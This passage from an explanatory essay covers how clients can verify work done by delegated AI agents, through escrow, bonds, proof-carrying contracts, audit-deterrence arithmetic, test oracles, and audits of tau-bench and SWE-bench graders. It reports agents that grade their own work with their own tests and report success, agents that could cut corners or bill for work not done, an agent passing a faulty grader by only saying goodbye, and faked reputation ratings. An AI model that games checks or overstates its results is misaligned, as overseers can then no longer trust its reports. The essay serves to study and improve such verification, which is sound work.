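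The paper also sketches how to write the rule into A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents. Each task would list the evidence the worker must supply, the program that will validate it, and whether passing releases the payment. A worker that can't produce the evidence would have to decline the job. Without this addition, according to the paper, A2A accepts a task as complete when the worker marks it complete. *DelegateEval* (2026) applies the same idea to whole platforms and examines whether their agents keep producing verifiable results after feedback and changes in their environment.

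The paper describes four ways to verify a result:

- **Direct inspection.** The client examines the result, which requires the skill, the tools and permission to see it.
- **A trusted third party.** An auditing agent, a certified expert or a panel examines it for the client.
- **Cryptographic proof.** The worker proves that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input, if necessary without revealing the input.
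- **A verification game.** Several agents each give a verdict, and those who agree with the majority share a reward.

A cryptographic proof covers only the computation. For the Excel model, it could show that the formulas produced the totals, but not that the growth rate was sensible. Similarly, *TessPay* (2026) releases money from escrow on proof that the agent called the AI model and outside services it was supposed to call. An agent that misread their answers could still supply that proof.

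Checks on the parts can also miss a fault in the whole. Suppose the company in the Excel example has $200,000 in the bank and spends $150,000 a month. In January it signs a customer for $1.2 million, payable at $100,000 a month. The client gives three sheets of the model to three agents, each with its own acceptance test.

| Part | Acceptance test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The total equals the value of all contracts signed | Pass |
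| Costs | The total matches payroll and rent | Pass |
| Cash | Each closing balance equals the opening balance plus revenue minus costs | Pass |

The revenue sheet puts the whole $1.2 million in January, as its contract requires. The cash sheet adds that figure to the bank balance as if the customer had already paid. The finished model shows $500,000 in the bank at the end of June, but the company will run out of money at the end of April.

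Every agent kept to its contract, but one sheet used "revenue" for money promised and another used it for money received. The test against last year's bank balances would probably catch this, unless all of last year's customers paid in full on signing. To rely on the three small tests, somebody would have to show that the whole is right whenever all the parts pass. The rule for splitting tasks doesn't supply that argument, and the argument would itself need checking.

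Some parts of the work are also hard to split into pieces that can be checked. A client who wants to know whether 40% annual growth is sensible can check that the market report exists, that it gives the figure the agent quoted, and that the agent's arithmetic is right. Whether this company will grow like that market is still a matter of judgment. Tomasev and Yadav (2026), in *How agents can delegate better*, concede that it may not always be possible to make a plan in which everything can be reliably graded. They see an advantage in finding the parts that need judgment, because those are the best use of a human expert's time. This claim is more modest than that of the original paper, which describes the method as a binding constraint, but it is more realistic.

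### When the worker hires another worker

In a chain where A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore makes B responsible to A for the whole job, including C's part. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims it from B, and B tries to recover it from C.

B may not want to reveal its supplier, and A may be unable to watch C directly, so A has to rely on B's check. The paper suggests that a third party could certify B's methods. B's signed report might give C's work a quality score of 0.87. A can confirm the signature instantly, but it doesn't show how B arrived at that score. If B misses 30% of C's mistakes, those mistakes still reach A with a valid signature.

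For longer chains, the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human client for new authority. Accepting liability works like insurance, so it is worth only as much as the company behind the agent can pay.

### Who gets paid when nobody objects

The same paper combines escrow with a bond, a sum the worker deposits before starting. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within an agreed period and posts a matching bond. If an automatic procedure can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it, and the smart contract returns or confiscates the money accordingly. An error that surfaces after that period still damages the worker's reputation.

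Settling disputes by panel is cheap because most jobs never reach one, but it depends on the client noticing that something is wrong. The client also needs some confidence in the panel. If a client would recover $300 by winning and forfeit a $100 bond by losing, a challenge is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 25%.

In DeepMind's scheme, a client who says nothing pays the worker. The draft Ethereum standard by Crapis and colleagues has the opposite default. The client can't withdraw the money after funding a job, which protects the worker. But after the deadline anyone can trigger a refund, even if the worker has delivered and the evaluator has failed to respond. A client who is also the evaluator could keep the spreadsheet, say nothing and get the money back.

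The standard requires the client to name an evaluator and describe the job, but not to say how the evaluator will check it. Google's contract states how the work will be checked, but not who will check it. Under the standard, the evaluator can be a program, such as one that verifies a cryptographic proof, or it can combine several opinions. In the public discussion of the standard by Crapis and colleagues, a developer reported a test in which three AI models examined a delivery. Two approved it and one found the evidence insufficient. The evaluator rejected the job because its threshold was higher than two-thirds, which meant all three models had to approve. If each model wrongly rejected 5% of good work, and they erred independently, the worker would lose the fee on 14% of good jobs.

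People have begun to use the standard. Another participant in the discussion welcomed one deployment as the first in production that they knew of. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a similar escrow in which the worker also posts collateral and the client can pay a premium for extra cover.

### A contract that a program enforces

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) aims to prevent breaches while the agent is working, since compensation can't undo every harm. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

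In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock blocks the booking. The hotel then gets a rating of 5, which is still too low, and the agent books another rated 8. The agent also tries and fails to collect the fee while the visa is pending. Once the agent can prove that the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock releases the fee without needing the family's approval, so the family can't withhold it.

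No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so when both sides sign, they choose an "expert" to provide the ratings. Here the expert is an AI model that reads photos and reviews, and the contract treats its ratings as true. The Airlock will always enforce the minimum rating of 7, even if flattering photos have led the model to rate a hotel too highly.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a contract can't correct errors in its terms. In their own example, the formula for the goal requires a confirmed booking for each of the three nights but doesn't require the same hotel, so bookings in three distant cities would satisfy it. They suggest that parties reuse reviewed templates for common jobs. This would help with gaps like this one, which few families would find by reading the symbols.

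### Work that the buyer can't judge afterwards

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets for repairs and medical care. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality the buyer can't judge even after buying them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking. In car repairs, a standard example, the owner knows the car runs again but can't tell whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still have this worry after they have paid the bill.

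Agents' work can fall into any of these categories. A client can check a factorisation before paying for it and will soon notice an app that crashes. But a client may never learn that an app has a security hole, or that a forecast came out right by luck.

Sutter (2023) lists three ways expert sellers cheat: they provide too much, provide too little, or charge for more than they provided. A company that rents out agents could run needless searches and bill for them, skip half the sources, or charge for an expensive model while using a cheap one. Logs of the agent's calls would help with the last of these, but less with the first two, because the client would need to know how much searching the job required.

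Liability helps only if somebody eventually finds the defect and can trace it to the worker. If an agent books the wrong week, the client can prove it with a calendar. But if sales fall 20% short of a forecast, the cause may be careless work or a recession, and a court or panel would need an expert to determine which.

Reputation has the same weakness, because clients can only rate what they can see. A worker that produces well-formatted spreadsheets built on bad assumptions may earn excellent ratings. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy jobs.

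Ratings are also easy to fake. Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation records or deposits to guard against dishonest evaluators in valuable jobs, and they give ERC-8004, a related standard for recording agents' identities and ratings, as an example. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004 records on three blockchains up to May 2026. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated accounts posing as independent ones. One operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten perfect scores, and 79 of them were never active again. At least 98% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had hired the agent.

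A single rating could also ruin an honest agent's average, because the standard averages the scores but puts almost no limit on their size. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one score of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9, across 1,552 ratings, to zero. The median cost of submitting a rating was under six cents on all three blockchains. ERC-8004 also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, which would be more useful to a client than ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of it.

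### When an audit deters

A client who can't check every job can check some of them and make the worker pay for any defect. Suppose a worker saves *s* by cutting corners. The client audits a job with probability *p*, the audit detects the defect with probability *d*, and a worker who is caught loses *B*, which may include the fee, the bond and future business. Cutting corners then gains the worker *s* and costs *p* × *d* × *B* on average. A worker who cares only about money does the job properly if

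*p* × *d* × *B* ≥ *s*.

Let *s* be $40, *p* be 0.2 and *B* be $400. If the audit detects 90% of defects, the expected loss is $72, which is enough to deter cutting corners. If it detects 30%, the expected loss is $24, and cutting corners is still profitable. With these figures, the audit has to detect at least half the defects to deter it.

The client can partly make up for a weak audit. At *d* = 0.3, auditing a third of jobs would be enough, as would raising the loss to about $667. But if the audit detects only 5% of defects, even auditing every job gives an expected loss of just $20. The client would have to audit every job and set a penalty of at least $800, and many workers couldn't post a bond that large to deter a $40 shortcut. If the audit can't detect the defect at all, no penalty will deter the shortcut. The oracle problem therefore remains, because a contract can set the audit rate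 and the penalty, but *d* depends on whether anybody can recognise bad work.

False rejections weaken the deterrent too. If the audit wrongly condemns sound work with probability *f*, an honest worker also loses *p* × *f* × *B* on average, and the condition becomes

*p* × (*d* − *f*) × *B* ≥ *s*.

An audit that detects 90% of defects but also rejects 45% of sound work gives 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.45) × 400 = $36, which is too little, because the worker gains less from honesty when the auditor is likely to find fault anyway.

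In the discussion of Crapis and colleagues' Ethereum standard, a developer proposes that evaluators put up deposits, and says that they must stand to lose more than they could gain from corruption. This is the audit condition with *p* and *d* both equal to 1. An evaluator who expects to escape detection nine times out of ten would need to put up a deposit ten times as large.

The condition also assumes a worker who responds to money. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that legal obligations wouldn't by themselves give an AI agent a reason to care about breaking them. The penalty falls on the company that runs the agent, which can respond by using a better model or testing more carefully. But the penalty can't deter mistakes the company doesn't know its agent is making.

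### Why checkers stop looking

So far the client has simply chosen *p*. In practice a person or company has to do the checking, which takes time and money. If nearly all the work is good, a checker who approves everything unread will seldom be wrong. But once checkers stop looking, workers can do poor work without being caught. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

Suppose it costs a checker $9 to examine a job properly, finding a defect earns them $100, and they detect 90% of the defects in the jobs they examine. If a share *e* of jobs is defective, examining a job earns 0.9 × $100 × *e* on average, which covers the $9 only if at least 10% of jobs are defective. A worker who saves $40 by cutting corners but loses $400 if caught will cut corners unless the checker examines more than about one job in nine. In this simple model, the two sides reach a balance when 10% of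 jobs are defective and the checker examines one in nine.

Doubling the worker's penalty to $800 doesn't reduce the share of defective jobs in this balance. The checker looks half as often, because looking still becomes worthwhile when 10% of jobs are defective. To reduce that share, the client has to make looking cheaper, reward the checker more for each defect found, or find a checker who detects more defects. With a checker who detects only 30% of defects, the share rises to 30%.

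Verification games can have the same problem. If 95% of results are right and the reward goes to the majority, a checker can earn it nearly every time by answering "correct" without looking. AI checkers don't get bored, but the companies that run them can save money by using a cheaper model or a shorter examination. The Airlock largely avoids the problem for anything it can check by proof, because it is a program that checks every action, but its "expert" could still be careless.

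The client can plant known errors and pay checkers who find them. If one job in ten contains a planted error, the rewards cover the cost of checking even when every worker is honest. They then cost the client about $9 a job, the same as the checking itself. Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake the client thought of, and a checker may learn to find those and miss the rest.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of alarm fatigue, in which overseers receive so many approval requests that they begin to approve them by habit. It recommends letting routine steps through and asking for a written justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

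A badly designed fee can give the evaluator a reason to approve bad work. The sample code that Crapis and colleagues publish with their standard includes an evaluator fee, a percentage of the budget that the contract pays only if the evaluator approves the work. The published code sets the percentage to zero. If a marketplace raised it to 5%, the evaluator of a $1,000 job would earn $50 for approving the work unread and nothing for rejecting it because of a defect.

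## Automated oracles when nobody knows the right answer

An audit deters careless work only if the checker can recognise it. A program can check every job at little cost, but somebody has to give it a standard of correctness. When testers don't know the right output, they look for something else the program can compare.

### Where the standard comes from

Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four classes. A specified oracle relies on a formal description of what the program must do. A stack, for example, is a list in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. Its description may include the rule that adding an item and then removing it leaves the stack unchanged, unless the stack was already full. A program can test that rule with any item.

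A derived oracle relies on something that already exists, such as the previous version of the program. If an update should change only the colours of an invoice but also changes the total, comparing the invoice with the old version's reveals the error. An implicit oracle relies on expectations that apply to nearly every program, such as that it shouldn't crash. The fourth class is the human tester, who reads the output when no other oracle is available.

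Each class has its own weakness. Formal descriptions are rare and soon go out of date. The previous version may be wrong, and if the old invoice charged tax twice, the new one will pass the comparison only if it does too. Crashes are easy to detect, so testers often run a program on random inputs until it fails, but this misses a wrong total if the program doesn't crash. People are expensive, though testers can make their work easier. Barr and colleagues cite case studies in which people judged outputs faster and more accurately when the test inputs looked like real words instead of random characters.

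Tools can also propose rules based on a program's past runs. If the total has exceeded the tax on every invoice so far, the tool proposes that as a rule. Somebody then has to remove the rules that held only by coincidence, and in one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misjudged half of the incorrect rules.

Language models can base a verdict on what they learned in training, a source that the 2015 survey didn't include. In 17 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the verdict rested mainly on this source. If a model marks an invoice as wrong on that basis, the client has no rule to look up.

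### Two sines that should match

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between several outputs of one program. Suppose a worker delivers a program that calculates sines. The client has no table of correct values but knows that sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*. So the client runs the program on 0.5 and on π − 0.5 and checks that the two outputs match, apart from rounding.

Suppose the program uses only the first three terms of the standard series for the sine:

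*x* − *x*<sup>3</sup>/6 + *x*<sup>5</sup>/120.

A sine program should return the same value for 0.5 and 2.6416, because 2.6416 is π − 0.5, rounded to four decimal places. If it returns 0.479 for 0.5, which is correct to three decimal places, but 0.641 for 2.6416, the client knows that the program is faulty, though not which output is wrong. A program that doubles every sine would pass this test because it returns 0.959 for both inputs, even though both outputs are wrong.

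The client can add a second relation, sin<sup>2</sup>(*x*) + sin<sup>2</sup>(π/2 − *x*) = 1. The doubling program gives 4 and fails. A program that returns every sine with the wrong sign still passes both tests, so the client might also require positive outputs between 0 and π. Every added relation excludes some wrong programs, but the client can't tell when the list is long enough.

The relations can also be inequalities. A search for pages that contain either of two words should return at least as many results as a search for one of them, and researchers have used relations like this to test Google and Yahoo. In the Excel model, doubling the value of every customer contract should double revenue in every month. If the agent typed in March's revenue as a fixed number, March won't change and the client will notice. The test won't catch an implausible growth rate of 40%, or the cash sheet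 that treats a signed contract as money in the bank, because the resulting figures still double.

Agents' answers vary, so testers have to compare many runs statistically. A bank could change the applicants' names and check that a loan agent still approves about the same share of applications. Huo and colleagues consider metamorphic testing a useful foundation for testing agents, but say that nobody has yet built a comprehensive framework for handling their variability. Testers also have to think of the relations to check, and Barr and colleagues call automating this step the biggest challenge in the field.

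### When separate programs make the same mistake

In differential testing, the tester runs two separately written programs on the same input and investigates any difference in their outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

Engineers have used the same idea in working systems, under the name N-version programming. Several programs do the same job at once, and the system takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

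*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the independence assumption. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

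Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 of the million tests. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936, including those same 323. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one test. Comparing their results might still have exposed some of these shared failures, because each program produced 241 true-or-false results per test and the two could get different ones wrong.

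The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of these shared mistakes.

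Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not apply to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. More testing can't easily restore confidence in the theory. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion runs, and confirming that would take trillions of runs. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that lives depend on.

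The cost of writing every program several times used to limit the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have begun to experiment with them. But Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among programs from one model as the weakest evidence of this type. Agreement with an existing program by another team is stronger, and agreement with an independently developed reference program is stronger still.

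### GCC as a reference for Claude's compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes a project that had an excellent reference program. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three families of processor.

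At first, each agent picked a different failing test from existing collections and fixed the fault behind it. This stopped working when they reached the kernel, because it is one enormous program and every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. A kernel that fails to start also doesn't show which of its thousands of files the compiler got wrong.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler he could assume was correct. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it broke, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, so Carlini needed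 a further search to find those pairs.

Comparison with GCC could settle whether Claude's compiler translated the kernel correctly, but a client also cares about the speed and size of the compiled code and the design of the compiler. The finished compiler produced slower code than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations off. It still called GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The design had to be judged by an expert. Chris Lattner, who created the rival compiler Clang, reviewed the code for Modular and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

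Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added a system that tested each change before accepting it.

By October 2026, hobbyists were using a similar method with AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes this partly to the computer's ability to check the result against the original automatically. The original game defines correct behavior, so a faithful copy has to reproduce its bugs. Comparing the two can't show whether the rebuilt source code is readable.

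Most clients don't have a program that already gives the right answers, because if they did, they would usually just use it. The main exceptions are jobs where the client wants the same behaviour in a different form, such as a faster version or a translation into another programming language. The developer Willison (2026) highlights Lattner's observation that such rewrites are becoming work for AI. A C compiler can also be compared with unusually many other programs, since dozens of independent C compilers exist, as the computer scientist Regehr points out. Only five of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review relied mainly on a separate program as the reference.

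The client can use last year's bank balances as a rough check on the Excel model, but only for last year. They could also pay somebody else for a second forecast and compare the two. Both forecasts may be reasonable even if they differ, and they may agree because both copied the same market report.

### When a model writes the expected answer

Without a reference, the client can ask a language model to write the tests, both the inputs and the expected outputs. For the leap-year function, the model might choose 1900, an excellent input, but wrongly give "true" as the expected output.

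Faulty tests written by a model more often have a wrong expected output than a bad input. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests for seven collections of programming problems, and examined the faulty ones by hand. In six of the collections, between 80% and 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. In the seventh, none had a bad input. These figures are shares of the faulty tests, so they don't show how often the model wrote a faulty test.

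Their remedy has several agents criticise each expected output from different angles. A model then writes its own version of the program, runs the tests on it, and revises any test that fails. With the slightly larger GPT-4.1-mini, this method got 58% of the expected outputs right on one difficult collection, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. The revision step can fail if the model has misread the problem, because its program and its tests may then agree on the wrong answer.

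A later study, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), measured accuracy more strictly. It used 114 programming-contest problems, each with three programs that the contest had accepted as correct, and counted only inputs on which all three programs agreed. The expected outputs from a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched the agreed answer 28% of the time, and those from a model with 9 billion matched it 50% of the time. Both models are small by current standards.

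A common shortcut is to discard the model's expected output and use whatever one accepted program returns. Liang and colleagues found that this can make a method for generating tests look much better than it is. When a single accepted program supplied the answers, a method that made small changes to existing test inputs seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by about 12 percentage points on these problems. After the other accepted programs had checked the same tests, the gain fell to about 2 points.

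Most of the trouble came from invalid inputs. If a problem promises that a list will contain at least one item, a test with an empty list is invalid, and correct programs may do anything with it. Treating one program's response as the right answer makes any program that responds differently look faulty. Two doctoral students examined 300 inputs on which the accepted programs had disagreed or failed. With the results weighted to represent the full set, they jointly judged 94% of such inputs invalid. They judged nearly 4% valid, so even a program the contest had accepted can be wrong.

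Stronger models with precise instructions do far better. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 wrote tests for three small online services, and only 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests required incorrect behaviour. Most of these wrong tests concerned behaviour the specification had left open. The tasks differ too much from the contest problems for a direct comparison.

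### Tests from the agent that wrote the code

Coding agents usually write their own tests and then report that everything passes. Sion and April describe three reasons to distrust these reports. First, an agent that works until its tests pass may stop at one of the many wrong programs that pass them. Second, if the agent has misread the specification, its code and its tests can share the mistake. In the Excel example, an agent that confuses signed contracts with cash would test that January's balance includes the whole $1.2 million. Third, even an agent that fully understands the specification tests only the cases it thought of.

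Their experiment gave evidence of the last problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of the three services five times and wrote tests for them. All 15 programs passed tests that the agent had never seen. Sion and April then measured how well the agent's own tests detected mistakes, using 46 deliberate faults, each of which was one small edit to a correct program.

The agent's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average. A second copy of the same model, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation or tests, detected 95.4%. One service, for example, had to recognise a repeated payment request even if the user had logged out and in again. The agent had programmed this correctly every time but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it without any test failing.

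The difference came from a few of the 46 faults. The second copy did better on 11, the agent's own tests did better on one, and they tied on 34. On one of the three services there was no difference. These results cover only faults that Sion and April or other models invented, because the agent made none of its own.

Sion and April adapt their conditions for independence from a standard for critical software. The tester shouldn't see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The builder shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the tester, and the tester shouldn't benefit when the builder succeeds. The builder receives only examples of failures, not the tests themselves, so it can't tailor its program to them. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which grades repairs to real software, withhold their tests for the same reason.

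The order of the work matters too. The second copy wrote tests from the specification alone before reading the code, and these tests found most of the faults. In 91% of runs, writing them also raised at least one question about the specification, such as whether a blank payment reference was valid.

Using a different company's model made less difference than one might expect. When Sion and April replaced the second Claude with GPT-5.5, it detected 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests did. They tried only one such pair, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this job. Errors that AI judges share are still a serious problem. In *A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess*, bshastry (2026), who looks for bugs in separately written versions of Ethereum's software, sensibly recommends choosing a checker from a different lineage, because related models tend to make the same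 errors.

Independent tests can also reject good work. If a single failed test had been enough to block a release, the second copy's tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. The main cause was an error in Sion and April's own software, which ran every test without supplying its inputs, so tests that needed inputs failed on every program. The builder pointed out the error in one of its replies. With the error corrected, the tests would still have blocked eight of the 15.

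### Planting faults in the oracle

An established way to check tests is to insert a fault into a program on purpose and see whether a test fails, as Sion and April did. Testers seldom check an oracle this way, although a faulty oracle can make every verdict it gives unreliable. Fewer than half the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review measured oracles by the planted faults they catch. More studies measured how closely an oracle resembled a known one.

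Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, planted faults in the oracle of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The oracle computes what the company's database should contain if the agent has done the job and compares that with its actual contents. It also searches the agent's replies for certain words. Chen wrote eight checks for this oracle and tested them on seven classes of defect.

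| Defect | What the faulty oracle does | A check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| State mutation | Alters the database while grading and leaves it altered | Compare the database before and after grading |
| Exception leak | Restores the database only if grading finishes without an error | Cause an error halfway through |
| Actions not restored | Restores the database but not the record of the agent's actions | Grade the same attempt twice |
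| Order dependence | Gives a verdict that depends on which attempts it graded earlier | Grade the attempts in another order |
| Saturated oracle | Passes everything | Submit an attempt that does nothing |
| Database-blind oracle | Looks only at the agent's words | Submit an attempt that says the right words but changes nothing |
| Strict output match | Rejects harmless differences in spelling | Submit a correct answer with another accepted spelling |

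Chen made three versions of each defect and planted them in the shop's oracle, the airline's oracle and an artificial one. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the defect demonstrably changed how the oracle behaved. The checks detected 54 of those and raised no false alarms on sound oracles. All three misses involved the same version of a defect, which makes the oracle hide its own internal errors. The check for errors found none, so it registered as inapplicable and reported no problem.

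One of the seven defects was real. To compute the correct result, the original τ-bench oracle reset the database and ran the reference solution, but it never restored the agent's version. The benchmark's own software was unaffected because it read the verdict immediately. Chen's software graded each attempt again afterwards, when the database held the reference solution's result instead of the agent's. As a result, an agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check.

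When Chen replayed 4,320 recorded attempts on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The error had inflated some agents' scores more than others, so the ranking changed too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus moved from second to first, though its lead over the next model was too small to be conclusive.

A client can use the simplest of these checks without programming. For example, before relying on a checker for financial models, the client can submit an empty workbook, which should fail, and one known to be correct, which should pass. More elaborate checks need access to the oracle's internals. Chen couldn't apply the method to a second, separately built benchmark. Chen also invented all the planted defects, so 54 out of 57 isn't an estimate of what share of unknown defects the checks would find.

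## Hidden tests as graders of code

Chen's planted defects can't show how often real oracles go wrong. Since 2024, people have searched several times for real defects in SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks. They found many, though their counts differ.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects describe a bug or a missing feature in an "issue". A developer proposes a change in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. After running the tests and discarding unusable cases, they had 2,294 tasks.

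The agent receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the code as it stood before the fix, 438,000 lines on average. It delivers a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the developer's own fix is in place. They check that the patch solves the problem, and every task has at least one.
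- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the developer's fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A patch counts as correct only if all of these tests pass. They make a good oracle because people who knew the software wrote them, a computer can run them on any number of patches, and the agent can't tailor its work to them. But the developers wrote them to confirm one fix, not to judge other possible fixes.

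Suppose the client of the Excel model wrote hidden tests in the same spirit. They could be faulty in several ways.

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict test | Looks for the June balance on a sheet called "Cash", a name the client never gave the agent | False rejection |
| Misaligned test | Requires a tax forecast that the client never requested | False rejection |
| Under-covering test | Checks the June balance and no other month | False acceptance |

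### The clean-up of 2024

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large audit. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer rated it 2 or higher on either criterion.

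In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library notices that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether they are missing something. The hidden test requires the function to display a particular two-sentence warning that the setting is out of date. The developers settled on that wording while discussing the pull request, which the agent can't see, so even an agent that understood the problem perfectly could have almost no chance of passing.

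The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions and 38.3% because their descriptions were vague. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 that remained and called them SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model's best score was 33.2% on this set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

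The clean-up focused on false rejections. Developers had to rate whether the tests would unfairly reject good solutions, but they could report tests that bad patches could easily pass only in a free-form field for other major problems. A task with such tests could therefore still get through the screening.

### A function name missing from the task

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were still flawed. Of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions solved, they examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. They were deliberately strict so that 10% would be an upper bound.

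OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a less favourable result. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for behaviour missing from the description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

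One of the over-strict tests belongs to a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user points out that pyreverse ignores type hints, a programmer's notes on what kind of value a variable should hold, and wants the diagrams to include them.

The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation` and tests that import it by name. The name appears nowhere in the task. Suppose an agent puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, or adds a few lines to an existing function. The diagrams now include the type hints, as the user requested. But when the grader loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and raises an import error, so the patch fails before any test checks the diagrams.

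The hidden tests for one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, are misaligned with the task description. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to a hard subset of the benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of failure, so they should be more common in this subset than in the whole benchmark. The engineers judged about 82 tasks flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks outside this subset, which may include more flawed ones.

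Even 16% is well above Brand and Denain's upper bound. Some of the difference probably comes from having more reviewers, since six people will notice more faults than one or two. The difference also suggests that careful people disagree about when a demanding test becomes unfair.

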